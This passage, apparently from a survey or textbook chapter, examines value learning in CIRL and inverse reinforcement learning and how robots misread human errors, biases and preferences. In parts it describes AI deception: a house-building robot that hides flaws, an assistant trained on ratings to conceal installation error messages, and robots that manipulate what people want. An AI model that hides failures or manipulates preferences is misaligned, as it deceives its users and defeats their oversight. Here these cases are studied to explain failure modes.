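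The robot won't offer a hint if hints carry any penalty. It reasons that a person who wants the puzzle solved will solve it alone, and that a person who doesn't want it solved has no use for a hint. Suppose a solution is worth 5 to someone who wants it and 0 to anyone else, the penalty for a hint is 1, and the robot initially considers the two cases equally likely. If it accounted for the person's inability to solve the puzzle alone, it would learn nothing about what she wants when she gave up, and a hint would be worth 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5 on average. Because it withholds the hint, it never sees her use one to finish the puzzle.

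The robot can make this mistake even if it correctly predicts that she will give up. In CIRL, it learns about θ by comparing her behaviour with ideal play, whatever it knows about her real abilities. A designer could fix some cases by removing impossible actions from the game, such as reaching a high shelf from a wheelchair. The puzzle is harder to fix this way, because she is physically able to write down the solution but can't find it.

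### Inconsistent preferences

Some people's choices are circular. A woman offered two things at a time picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No reward function fits these choices, because A would have to be worth more than itself. When she is offered all three, she picks A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3.

Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses equally likely:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
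| Reward under θ₀ | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Reward under θ₁ | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The robot can show her any two options, or all three, but showing all three reduces the reward by 1. It expects her to pick the best option shown, so it calculates that showing B and C will earn 10 under either hypothesis, compared with 9 for showing all three and an average of 7.5 for either pair that includes A. So it shows her B and C, and she picks B. If the robot assumes that she is noisily rational with β = 1, her choice raises its probability for θ₀ from 50% to 99.3%.

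Other menus would have led the robot to different conclusions. If the human had seen all three options, she would have picked C half the time and B a third of the time, which favours θ₁. If she had seen only A and B, she would have picked A. Since A is worthless under both hypotheses, that choice would have given the robot reason to doubt them both. The robot avoids these menus because it expects less reward from them, even if it can predict how she would actually respond.

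There may be no right answer here. The robot would do better to stay uncertain and look for other evidence, such as how she would like to resolve the conflict between her choices.

### Undetected flaws

A person may also approve of something because she can't see what is wrong with it. Suppose a robot builds houses, and their owner either approves each one or has it torn down. The robot builds a flawless house 80% of the time. It can leave any flaws visible, or it can hide them, which always works. It doesn't know whether she minds being deceived:

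| | Honest house, approved | Deceptive house, approved | Either house, torn down |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀: she minds | 10 | −100 | 0 |
| θ₁: she likes it | 10 | 11 | 0 |

Honest building earns 8 on average, because she rejects the 20% of houses with visible flaws. Suppose the robot considers θ₀ and θ₁ equally likely. It expects an owner who minds deception to reject a deceptive house, so building one should earn 0.5 × 11 = 5.5. That is 2.5 less than honest building, but her decision will show which hypothesis is true. If she likes deception, each later house can earn 11 instead of 8. Since the robot gives this a probability of 0.5, the expected gain is 1.5 per later house. The experiment is worthwhile if the robot will build at least two more houses afterwards.

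She does mind deception, but she can't see that the robot has hidden anything, so she approves the house. The robot becomes certain that she likes being deceived. It goes on hiding flaws, and each house she approves has a true reward of −100. The robot makes this mistake because both players in CIRL see the full state of the world. So in the model, an owner who approves a deceptive house knows that it is deceptive.

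The same thing can happen when developers train AI systems on human ratings. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from a user who sees only the log. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to her and an untouched computer 0. When she sees no error message, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant changed nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure. She therefore rates a failure −5 if the error message is visible and −1 if it is hidden, so training on her ratings rewards the assistant for hiding it.

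Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which the assistant gives up real value to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail. They proved that if what the human sees depends only on the state, any suboptimal policy produced by training on her ratings must show at least one of these faults.

A robot can have a reason to hide information from a person even if it knows what she wants. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that her random mistakes can give it one. Suppose β is 1 and filter coffee is better for her than instant, by one point with old beans and by nine with fresh ones. Old and fresh beans are equally common. If she knows which she has, she picks wrongly 27% of the time with old beans and hardly ever with fresh ones,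 and loses 0.14 points a day on average. If the robot hides the date on the bag, she goes by the average difference of five points, picks wrongly only 0.7% of the time, and loses 0.03 points a day. Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this deception, because a person who knows the robot's policy can still form accurate beliefs about how likely each state is.

The robot might also change what she wants. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* analyses a case in which the human pursues one goal if the robot manipulates her, for instance with propaganda or drugs, and another if it doesn't. The robot can then, in practice, choose her goal, and it has a reason to choose whichever is easier to satisfy.

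### Values the robot cannot represent

In all these cases, either the true θ was among those the robot considered, or no θ fitted. A robot can also go wrong because the human cares about something the robot cannot represent. She may then be acting perfectly well but seem to the robot to be making mistakes.

Milli and colleagues studied this in a game where, each round, a human sees ten new actions and orders a robot to take one. The robot can obey or take a different action. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its ten features. If the robot uses the right features, it can infer the weights from the human's orders and take the action with the highest reward under its average estimate of those weights. On average, this earns at least as much as always obeying, and more if the human sometimes gives bad orders.

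Suppose, however, that a coffee robot knows only how strong each coffee is. It can make a weak, medium or strong one, and the woman orders the medium one because it comes with oat milk. The strong coffee should be best if she likes strength and the weak one if she dislikes it, so no weight on strength makes the medium coffee the single best choice. The robot therefore treats her first order as a mistake and brings her something else.

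When Milli and colleagues hid features from the robot, it obeyed less often than it should have, and it could earn less than a robot that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with only the right ones, and eventually did as well as it would have with those. If the coffee robot also tracked the cup's colour, it might at first think she had ordered the medium coffee for its blue cup. It would still bring her that coffee, and would learn from her later orders that she didn't care about the colour. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

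A robot can also check whether it lacks a feature. In the version that Milli and colleagues tested, it obeys the first ten orders even if it disagrees with them, and works out for each one whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had seen. A robot with the right features almost always would have, provided that it picks the most probable θ and uses no prior. If it often wouldn't have, it probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the original when it lacked features and equally well when it didn't.

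Hadfield-Menell gave Filan the example of Facebook's recommendation system, which has features for how much people engage with the site but none for how much they regret it. He warned that a system like this can end up "confidently wrong". More data only makes it more certain of a wrong answer, because the right one isn't among those it can represent.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, devised a measure of how much damage missing features can do, which they call the teaching risk:

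ρ(A; w) = max ⟨w, v⟩ over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Here w is the list of true reward weights, scaled to have length 1, and the matrix A turns the true features into the ones the robot sees. If Av = 0, the robot can't notice a change of v in the features. The teaching risk is therefore the largest change in reward that an unnoticeable feature change of size 1 can cause. It lies between 0 and 1. For example, if taste has a weight of 0.8 and temperature 0.6, the risk is 0.6 for a robot that can't measure temperature and 0.8 for one that can't measure taste.

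If the robot copies a demonstration so well that it can't detect any difference, the gap in true reward is at most ρ times the distance between the robot's true feature counts and the demonstration's. If the risk ρ is 0, the robot loses no true reward from its limited view.

The measure also shows another way in which an expert demonstration can be a poor lesson. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The robot can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The middle cell's reward is 0, so the robot sees nothing that affects the reward, and the teaching risk is 1. An expert goes to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the last two cells. To the robot, this looks the same as going to the left-hand end and doing the same there. The table gives the average reward per step once the demonstrator or robot has reached the cells in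 question:

| Demonstration | Its reward | Worst copy that looks the same to the robot | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells 4 and 5 (expert) | 0.75 | Cells 1 and 2 | −0.75 |
| Cells 3 and 4 | 0.25 | Cells 2 and 3 | −0.25 |

A cautious teacher would demonstrate cells 3 and 4, but this only limits the damage. Haug and colleagues suggest giving the robot the missing features, for example by adding a sensor. Their algorithm repeatedly adds whichever available feature most reduces the teaching risk. On simulated grids, robots learned significantly better this way than when they received features at random, and almost as well as when the teacher simulated the effect of every possible feature, which took much longer.

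The teaching risk is a cautious measure, and robots in these simulations often did well even when it was fairly high. To calculate it, the teacher has to know the true weights and what the robot can see, so people who have trouble reporting what they value will have the same trouble deciding which sensor to add.

### Can a model of an imperfect human fix this?

One reply to these examples is that CIRL doesn't need a perfect human. The fast algorithm from Malik and colleagues also finds the robot's best policy for an imperfect one. It requires the designer to know her policy, and the policy has to be a function of her Q-values, the total reward she can expect from each action. They also assume that she has full information about the state. These conditions cover only one of the five errors:

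| Error | Does the method cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Yes | Noisy rationality is a function of the Q-values |
| False beliefs | No | The Q-values depend on how the world really works, not on how she thinks it works |
| Inability | No | If two actions have the same Q-value, the policy can't favour the easy one over the hard one |
| Inconsistent preferences | No | A policy that favours higher Q-values can't produce a circle |
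| Undetected flaws | No | She is assumed to see the full state |

Missing features also remain a problem, because the algorithm only considers values of θ that the designer has put into the game.

Other models of the human can account for more kinds of error. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sketches one that allows for habits and in which the value she places on each action depends on her beliefs, correct or not, about what other people will do. Lang and colleagues studied flaws that the human does not detect, assuming that the designer knows how she forms beliefs from what she sees. In some cases, her ratings then determine the true value of every course of action, up to a constant. In other realistic cases, several possibilities remain however many ratings she gives.

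A commenter on *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* considers such failings minor, because an AI can hardly be expected to work out what people want if they are irrational or don't know themselves. This defence is reasonable when preferences are circular, but it doesn't excuse the robot's mistakes about the puzzle and the house, where the woman knows what she wants.

The larger difficulty is that the designer has to know which errors a person makes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) lists methods that allow for short-sightedness, false beliefs and other specific errors, but cites a proof that a robot with the wrong model of human behaviour will almost always infer the wrong rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching the person for longer won't necessarily reveal the right model.

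## Can the robot work out the human's errors from behaviour alone?

A robot could learn to predict everything a person does and still not know what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a model in which the robot knows from the start what she would do in every possible situation and how the world would respond. It can learn nothing more by watching her, so its only remaining task is to separate her values from her errors.

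### One behaviour, many explanations

Their argument starts from the premise that behaviour is the joint product of values and a way of planning. A planner p is a rule that turns a reward function R into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner p contains all of a person's skill, habits and biases. The robot knows π and has to find the p and R that produced it, like someone who knows that two numbers multiply to 12 and has to name them.

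The next premise is that many pairs produce the same behaviour. Suppose a woman makes filter coffee every morning, although she could make instant.

| Her way of planning | Her values | What the robot should serve |
|---|---|---|
| She picks the best option | She prefers filter | Filter |
| She always picks the worst option | She prefers instant | Instant |
| She makes filter whatever her values are | She has no preference | Either |

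All three explanations predict filter coffee tomorrow and every day after that, so watching her on more mornings cannot distinguish them. Every possible reward function fits her behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores values and outputs π. This pairing is the whole proof of Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem.

The robot therefore has no safe course of action, because whatever it does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour. Ordinary degeneracy in IRL is milder, because a robot can reduce it by watching an optimal person in enough different environments. New environments don't help here, since a strange enough planner can explain what she does in all of them.

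### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. A person who always picks the worst option sounds contrived, so perhaps a robot that preferred simple explanations would reject her. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Their argument has three steps:

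1. A program for any pair that fits becomes a program for the policy with one short addition, "run this planner on these values". So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some artificial pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. In one, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she would do and 0 for anything else. Another reverses both the planner and the reward. A third has a planner that just outputs the policy, and a reward of zero for everything. These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
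3. A pair that people would find reasonable has to contain more information, such as which of her actions were mistakes and how bad they were.

Suppose the shortest program for everything she does takes 1,000,000 bits and each short addition takes 100. Every pair that fits her behaviour then needs at least 999,900 bits, and the artificial pairs need at most 1,000,100. If a pair with a reasonable account of her errors needs 1,002,000 bits, a robot that halves a theory's prior probability for each extra bit will favour the artificial pairs by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰⁰. It might then conclude that she wanted everything she ever did, including knocking the spoon off the counter.

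The third step is a plausible conjecture. Irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, can change how much she will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of her errors would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. A description of someone's errors therefore includes judgements that her behaviour doesn't determine.

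Even a reasonable pair of planner and values has a counterpart, with a reversed planner and the opposite values, that produces the same behaviour and is about as simple. Favouring simplicity might help a little here, since if the reversal took ten extra bits, the robot would favour the right pair over its counterpart by about 1,000 to 1. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and the robot would still rank both below the artificial pairs.

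### Do modest assumptions suffice?

One reply is to choose a programming language in which the reasonable pair is short, but the designer would have to know the pair already. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the planner that ignores values, because that planner runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and values to be about equally complex would exclude all three artificial pairs, but a robot could still use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

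A more principled approach is to treat biases as shortcuts that were efficient for a limited brain in the environment where humans evolved, and to work out the planner from that. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to be extremely difficult. They also reject the assumption it would require, that people want roughly what evolution favoured.

The most natural objection is that people work out each other's errors all the time. Someone who sees a friend run for a train and miss it doesn't conclude that she wanted to miss it, and other onlookers would agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and attribute it to shared assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational, which people didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope a small set will be enough for a robot to infer the rest from data.

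The modest assumption that people's actions generally help them get what they want rules out the worst explanations, such as the one in which the woman always picks the coffee she likes least. But the robot still has to know which of her actions are exceptions, and a wrong guess can do harm.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline. She expects it to take two weeks, but she has underestimated the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A robot that attributes her mistake to overvaluing short-term pleasures may conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

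Shah and colleagues cite a warning by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans that a wrong assumption of this kind can make a robot perform arbitrarily badly. Good predictions may hide the problem. Suppose someone does dull exercises for 99 days to pass an exam on day 100. A robot that infers she loves the exercises predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. Another robot correctly infers that she wants to pass but wrongly expects her to take two days off, so it is right on only 98%. A designer who judged the robots by their predictive accuracy would keep the first, which would go on giving her exercises after the exam.

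### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn how a person plans instead of having a designer specify it. They needed two assumptions, the first being that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. A person who consistently picks the worst option would also fit that assumption, so they added a second: either the robot knows the true rewards in some of the tasks, or it assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

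The researchers simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator in small grid worlds. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half also chose their actions with some randomness. A neural network learned to imitate how each one planned, and the robot then looked for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same network on optimal or noisily rational behaviour. The table shows how much of the maximum reward the robot earned by acting on the rewards it inferred.

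| Demonstrator | Robot assumes she is optimal | Robot assumes noisy rationality | Robot learns, with some rewards known | Robot learns, starting from near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Noisily rational | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Noisy and easily tempted | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |

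On average, learning gained 7 to 10 percentage points over the better of the two fixed assumptions. However, the network was itself an imperfect planner. When the researchers replaced it with an exact calculation, the robot earned 98% with an optimal demonstrator, compared with about 87% for the learning methods. The exact calculation also beat both learning methods with all five biased demonstrators whose choices weren't noisy. But it earned less than 9% with two of the noisy demonstrators, so its precision helped only when its assumptions were roughly right.

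When the robot had neither known rewards nor a near-optimal starting point, it earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward, but it predicted behaviour better than the robot that started from near-optimal planning. With an optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of her moves in rearranged grids, compared with 64% for the other robot. This result is a working example of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

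These assumptions may be hard to meet outside a simulation. The robot with known rewards had the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples, and real people may plan differently from one task to another.

### When a known error helps

Knowing a person's errors can prevent false conclusions, and it can also let the robot learn more from her than it would from a perfectly rational person. The short-sighted driver described earlier revealed how much she cared about speed, while the rational driver didn't. Chan and colleagues tested eight departures from perfect rationality in randomly generated tasks. For every one except a distorted response to gains and losses, the robot learned more at some strength of the bias than it did from perfectly rational behaviour.

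Optimism shows how this can happen. Suppose a person stands next to a hole on slippery ice, with one prize on each side of it. A rational person backs away from the hole whichever prize she prefers. An optimist heads straight for her favourite, so a robot that knows she is an optimist can tell which prize she prefers.

The benefit depends on knowing something about the error. When Chan and colleagues had the robot treat biased people as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In many cases it did much better than under noisy rationality if it knew the type of bias but not its strength. It also did better than under noisy rationality when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and giving later rewards too little weight.

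Inexperience can be informative in a similar way. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe a person who can take one of two actions to get an apple or a banana. If the fruit is random whichever action she takes, and she knows this, she has no reason to favour either action, so her choices reveal nothing about her taste. But a beginner who likes apples tends to repeat an action that happened to get her one, which reveals her preference.

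In a grid world with 25 possible reward functions, Giles and Chan found that a robot that mistook a human learner for someone with fixed habits gave the correct function a probability barely above the initial 4%. Knowing that the human was learning was usually enough for the robot to infer the correct function, even if it was wrong about the details of how she learned. The mistaken robot did worst with the earliest demonstrations, which supports letting people practise before recording them.

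### How wrong can the human model be?

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) expect that designers will never fully eliminate errors in their model of the human, except possibly in very narrow domains. It therefore matters whether a small error in that model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a robot with an almost perfect model of people can still fail to infer what they want. Suppose people who like weak coffee weigh out exactly 14.27 grams of beans slightly more often than the robot expects. If the habit is rare enough, the robot's model of them is almost perfect. But if all it has is a record of someone weighing out 14.27 grams, it will miss the only evidence that she likes weak coffee.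 The proof chooses the habit to fit whatever data the robot has, so Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice.

They also proved a more hopeful result. If θ* is the true reward parameter and θ̃ the robot's estimate, then under certain conditions

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The left side is the average squared error in the estimate. The KL divergence on the right measures how far the person's real policy π* is from the robot's model π̃, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant c comes from the main condition, strong log-concavity, which roughly requires the probability of each action to have a single, well-defined peak as θ varies. If c = 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. Cutting the divergence to 0.005 halves that limit to 0.1.

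Hong and colleagues tested this on Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game from the study of false beliefs. They recorded 10 people playing and trained a policy to imitate them. The robot had to infer the landing pad's location from the play. Its estimate improved as the researchers moved its model of the human from near-optimal play towards the imitated play. They saw no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the estimate. This is encouraging, but the location was a single number, and the robot had nothing else to infer.

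In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate reach a gloomier conclusion. They compare reward functions by how they rank all possible policies. The distance is 0 if two functions rank them identically, 1 if the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. For a robot that assumes noisy rationality, the worst cases are:

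| What the robot gets wrong | How far off the inferred reward can be |
|---|---|
| β, by any amount | 0 |
| Her policy, very slightly | Arbitrarily close to 1 |
| How much she discounts the future, very slightly | At least about 0.5 |
| How she thinks the world works, very slightly | At least about 0.5 |

As in the study of obedient robots, an error in β only rescales the rewards. A small error about her policy can produce a large distance when she is nearly indifferent. Suppose β is 1 and she prefers filter coffee to instant by 0.004 points, so she makes filter 50.1% of the time. If the robot puts this at 49.9%, it infers the opposite preference. The distance is then 1, the largest possible, even though serving her instant would lose her only 0.004 points, because the measure doesn't account for how much is at stake.

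A mistake about discounting can do more damage. Suppose a woman is indifferent about grinding tomorrow's beans today. The robot thinks she values tomorrow's rewards at 91% of today's, when the true figure is 90%. It could explain her indifference by assuming that grinding loses her 910 points today and gains her 1,000 tomorrow, since 0.91 × 1,000 = 910. At the true 90%, those rewards add up to a loss of 10 points. If she prefers filter coffee to instant by one point, this imaginary dislike of grinding would outweigh that preference.

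The robot could avoid this by considering only modest rewards. If it assumed that grinding subtracts 0.91 points and adds 1, the same mistake would create a false loss of only 0.01. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the designer would have to be sure the true one was still included.

They also criticise Hong and colleagues' measure of error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank every policy in opposite order. Their own theorems describe worst cases, in which a single bad example is enough. So neither paper establishes how accurate a human model has to be for an ordinary household task. The results do show that designers can worry less about β than about how people discount the future, especially since published estimates of human discount rates vary widely.

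### Learning from a mixed group

A household robot may learn from several people, each with her own habits and mistakes. Comparing them could help it separate the task from personal style. Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, divide the reward inferred from demonstrator i into two parts:

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢR̃ᵢ

R₀ is the reward that everyone shares, R̃ᵢ is the part specific to each person's strategy, and αᵢ sets how much that strategy counts. In one task, a robot arm must move a kettle to a burner. Some demonstrations involve pushing the kettle's body, and others involve holding its handle. Getting the kettle to the burner belongs in R₀, while the choice between pushing and holding belongs in R̃ᵢ.

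The method first infers a rough reward and policy for each strategy. It then adds increasing amounts of random movement to each policy and fits a smooth curve to the decline in performance. Finally, it fits the shared and personal rewards to these curves, with a penalty that keeps the personal rewards small. Because the curves show what makes performance better or worse, the robot can learn to outperform its teachers. Xue and colleagues report improvements of up to 300% over earlier methods.

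The experiments tested only two strategies per task, and most of the demonstrations came from simulations. The robot also had to know who had given each demonstration. More fundamentally, the method assumes that random movement makes behaviour worse. This assumption rules out a person who always picks the worst option, since random choices would improve her results, but the method still can't identify a mistake that everyone makes. If the whole family overfills the kettle, the robot may take a full kettle to be part of the task.

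Kim and colleagues' 2026 method, described earlier, also learns from groups of imperfect demonstrators, but it must be given an upper limit on the reward each one could be losing. In both cases, the extra demonstrators help because the designer already knows something about how they fail.

### What could break the tie

One possible source of outside information is how a person reaches her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he holds the winning pair.

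If Alice were a computer program, researchers could read her code to find out whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. With a human, they would need to know what the activity in her brain represents, which is itself a difficult problem.

The robot could also ask her. Her answer would provide evidence that her actions don't. It has the limits discussed earlier, though, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Skalse and Abate likewise suggest combining IRL with other sources of data.

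A more practical option is to watch her in tasks where the designer already knows what she wants, as Shah and colleagues did in simulation. This is harder with real people, because researchers can't directly observe a person's reward function and might misjudge it for the same reasons as the robot. Chan and colleagues chose simulated humans partly for this reason. Paying people for points, as Ho and colleagues did in the coloured-tile game, gives the designer a good idea of what they are trying to achieve. The robot could then learn what mistakes a person makes when playing for money. To use this at home, it would have to assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes when making coffee.

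## Can the designer choose tasks in which ordinary behaviour is informative?

In the office-supplies game, an expert who makes two items doesn't show how strongly she prefers one to the other. A designer could change the task instead of her behaviour.

### The paperclip task, changed

Suppose that in the learning phase she picks from the robot's own options instead of making two items. She doesn't have to think about teaching and takes the batch worth most to her.

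| θ | Her choice | Its value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4/9 | 90 staples | 90(1 − θ) |
| Between 4/9 and 5/9 | 50 of each | 50 |
| Above 5/9 | 90 paperclips | 90θ |

At each boundary, a pure batch and the mixed batch have equal value. In the deployment phase the robot makes whatever she chose, and its regret is zero for every θ.

In the original task, an expert makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/2, and the robot responds with 90 staples. This is the wrong batch if θ lies between 4/9 and 1/2. The regret there is 50 − 90(1 − θ) = 90θ − 40, which rises steadily from 0 to 5. With every θ equally likely, the average regret from this side is the area of a triangle:

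½ × (1/2 − 4/9) × 5 = ½ × 1/18 × 5 = 5/36

The paperclip side adds the same amount, so expert demonstrations cost the robot 5/18 of a unit on average, or about 0.28.

That loss is small, but the new task eliminates it, and she only has to recognise the best outcome. Errors near a boundary also do little harm. For example, if θ is 0.46 and she mistakenly takes the 90 staples, the robot copies her and loses 1.4.

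To set this task, the designer needs to know which decisions the robot will face later, but not θ. If those decisions change, the task may no longer be the right one. Suppose the robot's next job is to make either 80 staples or 60 of each. The boundary is now at θ = 1/4, and her earlier choice of 90 staples doesn't show which side of it her θ is on.

### Starting where the choice is close

In a navigation task, the designer can often change what a demonstration reveals just by changing where it starts. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, devised an algorithm that picks the starting points. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the demonstrator always acts optimally. It then works as follows:

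1. Draw many possible sets of weights at random.
2. For each starting point, compute the expert's route and count how many sets of weights it would rule out. A set is ruled out if it would have made some other action better than the one she took.
3. Show the robot the route that rules out the most, and repeat until no route rules out any more.

Suppose a robot has to learn how much more battery energy dark ground uses than light ground. Anyone starting next to the target walks straight to it, so the route reveals nothing about energy use. Further away, an expert has to choose between crossing 3 dark squares and taking a longer route over 28 light ones. If she takes the longer route, she must think that a dark square uses more than 28/3, or about 9.3, times as much energy as a light one. If the longer route had only 6 light squares, her choice would show only that the ratio was above 2. The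 algorithm therefore searches for places where the alternatives are almost equally good.

Picking one route at a time may miss the best combination, but if each starting point has a single best route, the result is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as good as the best set of the same size. This is because a route never rules out more weights late in the sequence than it would have earlier. On two simulated maps, robots that learned from random starting points needed on average 16 times as many demonstrations in one pair of tasks, and 8 times as many in another, to do about as well as robots that learned from the chosen routes.

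People seldom find the most informative starting points without advice. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people online to teach a robot to cross a map. Participants picked a starting square, and the computer drew the best route from it. Five of the 40 people who received no advice chose optimally, compared with 17 of the 40 who were told that a path is more informative when the alternatives around its start are also good options. Advice lowered the robot's average uncertainty in all four tasks, although the difference was statistically significant in only one. A common mistake was to assume that the longest path would be the most informative.

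The algorithm is seriously limited for value learning because it needs the true weights as an input to compute what the expert will do from each starting point. A designer who had those weights could give them to the robot directly. The advice applies more widely than the algorithm, since a designer can look for a close choice without knowing the exact weights.

### Choosing starting points without knowing the reward

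A robot can use its belief about the weights in place of the true weights. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) have the robot draw possible reward functions from that belief and simulate how a noisily rational person would act under each one. The robot then requests a demonstration from the starting point where it expects the person's behaviour to be most informative.

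Which task is most informative depends on the aim. A robot that has to learn θ itself looks for whatever reduces its uncertainty about θ. A robot that only has to act well can ignore uncertainty that wouldn't change its actions. If it already knows that she prefers filter coffee to instant, it doesn't need to watch her choose again to learn how strongly. So the main method is to look for information about where the robot's current plan might be wrong.

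Under an older rule, the robot requests demonstrations where it finds the demonstrator's next action hardest to predict. But people are also unpredictable when nothing is at stake, so a coffee robot using this rule could repeatedly ask its owner to choose between identical mugs. Bajgar and colleagues tested the rule on a grid with a "jail" cell that no action could leave. An expert in jail acts at random, so the robot kept requesting demonstrations there indefinitely and learned nothing. With either of the new methods, it learned an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

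They also proved that the robot will eventually find a policy that is probably close to optimal, and they gave an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations. This is the first such guarantee for this kind of learning from noisy demonstrators, but the limit is extremely loose. With 100 states, four actions, β = 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is more than a trillion demonstrations for a policy that is within 0.1 of the best with 90% probability. In a simulation on a grid of 100 cells, a variant of the method met that standard within 50 demonstrations. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly as proof that the robot can't get stuck, and it assumes that the robot knows β.

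### A series of different tasks

Some preferences never show up in a single task, whatever state it starts in. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a robot that works with the same person on many tasks. Her total reward in each task is θ + R. The robot knows R, the reward for that particular task, such as parking the car. θ represents what she cares about in every task, such as not boxing in the neighbours.

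If the robot can choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. In the office-supplies example, it could ask the human to make either one staple, worth 1 − θ, or one paperclip, worth θ plus a known bonus b. She makes the paperclip if θ is greater than (1 − b)/2. If she makes a staple when there is no bonus, θ is below 1/2. If she then makes a paperclip when the bonus is 1/2, θ is above 1/4. A bonus of 1/4 then tests whether θ is above 3/8. Each choice halves the range of possible values, and after seven choices the range is less than 0.01 wide.

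Amin and colleagues do this for every state at once. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state whose reward is zero, and the robot adjusts the bonus for staying. The number of tasks needed for an accuracy of ε grows only as log(1/ε), however many states there are. However, each task requires her to show what she would do in every state, so seven tasks with 100 states require about 700 choices. The method also requires knowing what a bonus is worth to her on the same scale as θ, which may be as hard to learn as θ itself.

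Usually the robot can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues therefore also consider tasks that arrive in any order, even the worst possible one. The robot proposes a plan for each task, and the person demonstrates only if the plan surprises her by earning more than ε less than the best one. The procedure is:

1. Keep an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains every θ still possible.
2. Plan as if the θ at its centre were correct.
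3. After a surprise, use her demonstration to discard the half of the ellipsoid that conflicts with it.
4. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half, and continue.

Each surprise shrinks the ellipsoid by at least a fixed proportion, and a small region around the true θ always survives. If θ has d components, each between −1 and 1, this limits the total number of surprises to

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

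With ε = 0.1, that upper limit is about 100 surprises for three components and 1,065 for ten. Under any method, the number of surprises in the worst case grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). The upper limit holds however many tasks follow, because familiar tasks cause no surprise and the robot learns something from any unfamiliar task it fails. But the robot may never learn θ, because if she asks for the same thing every day, it will learn little beyond how to do that.

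The guarantee depends on demonstrations without mistakes. One bad demonstration can make the robot discard the half that contains the true θ, and the procedure can't recover it. The human also has to notice when a plan is poor. Amin and colleagues suggest that a plan shouldn't count as a mistake if she doesn't notice anything wrong with it. That is hard to accept in the earlier house-building example, where she approves houses with hidden flaws that she would hate.

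### Letting the robot choose the environment

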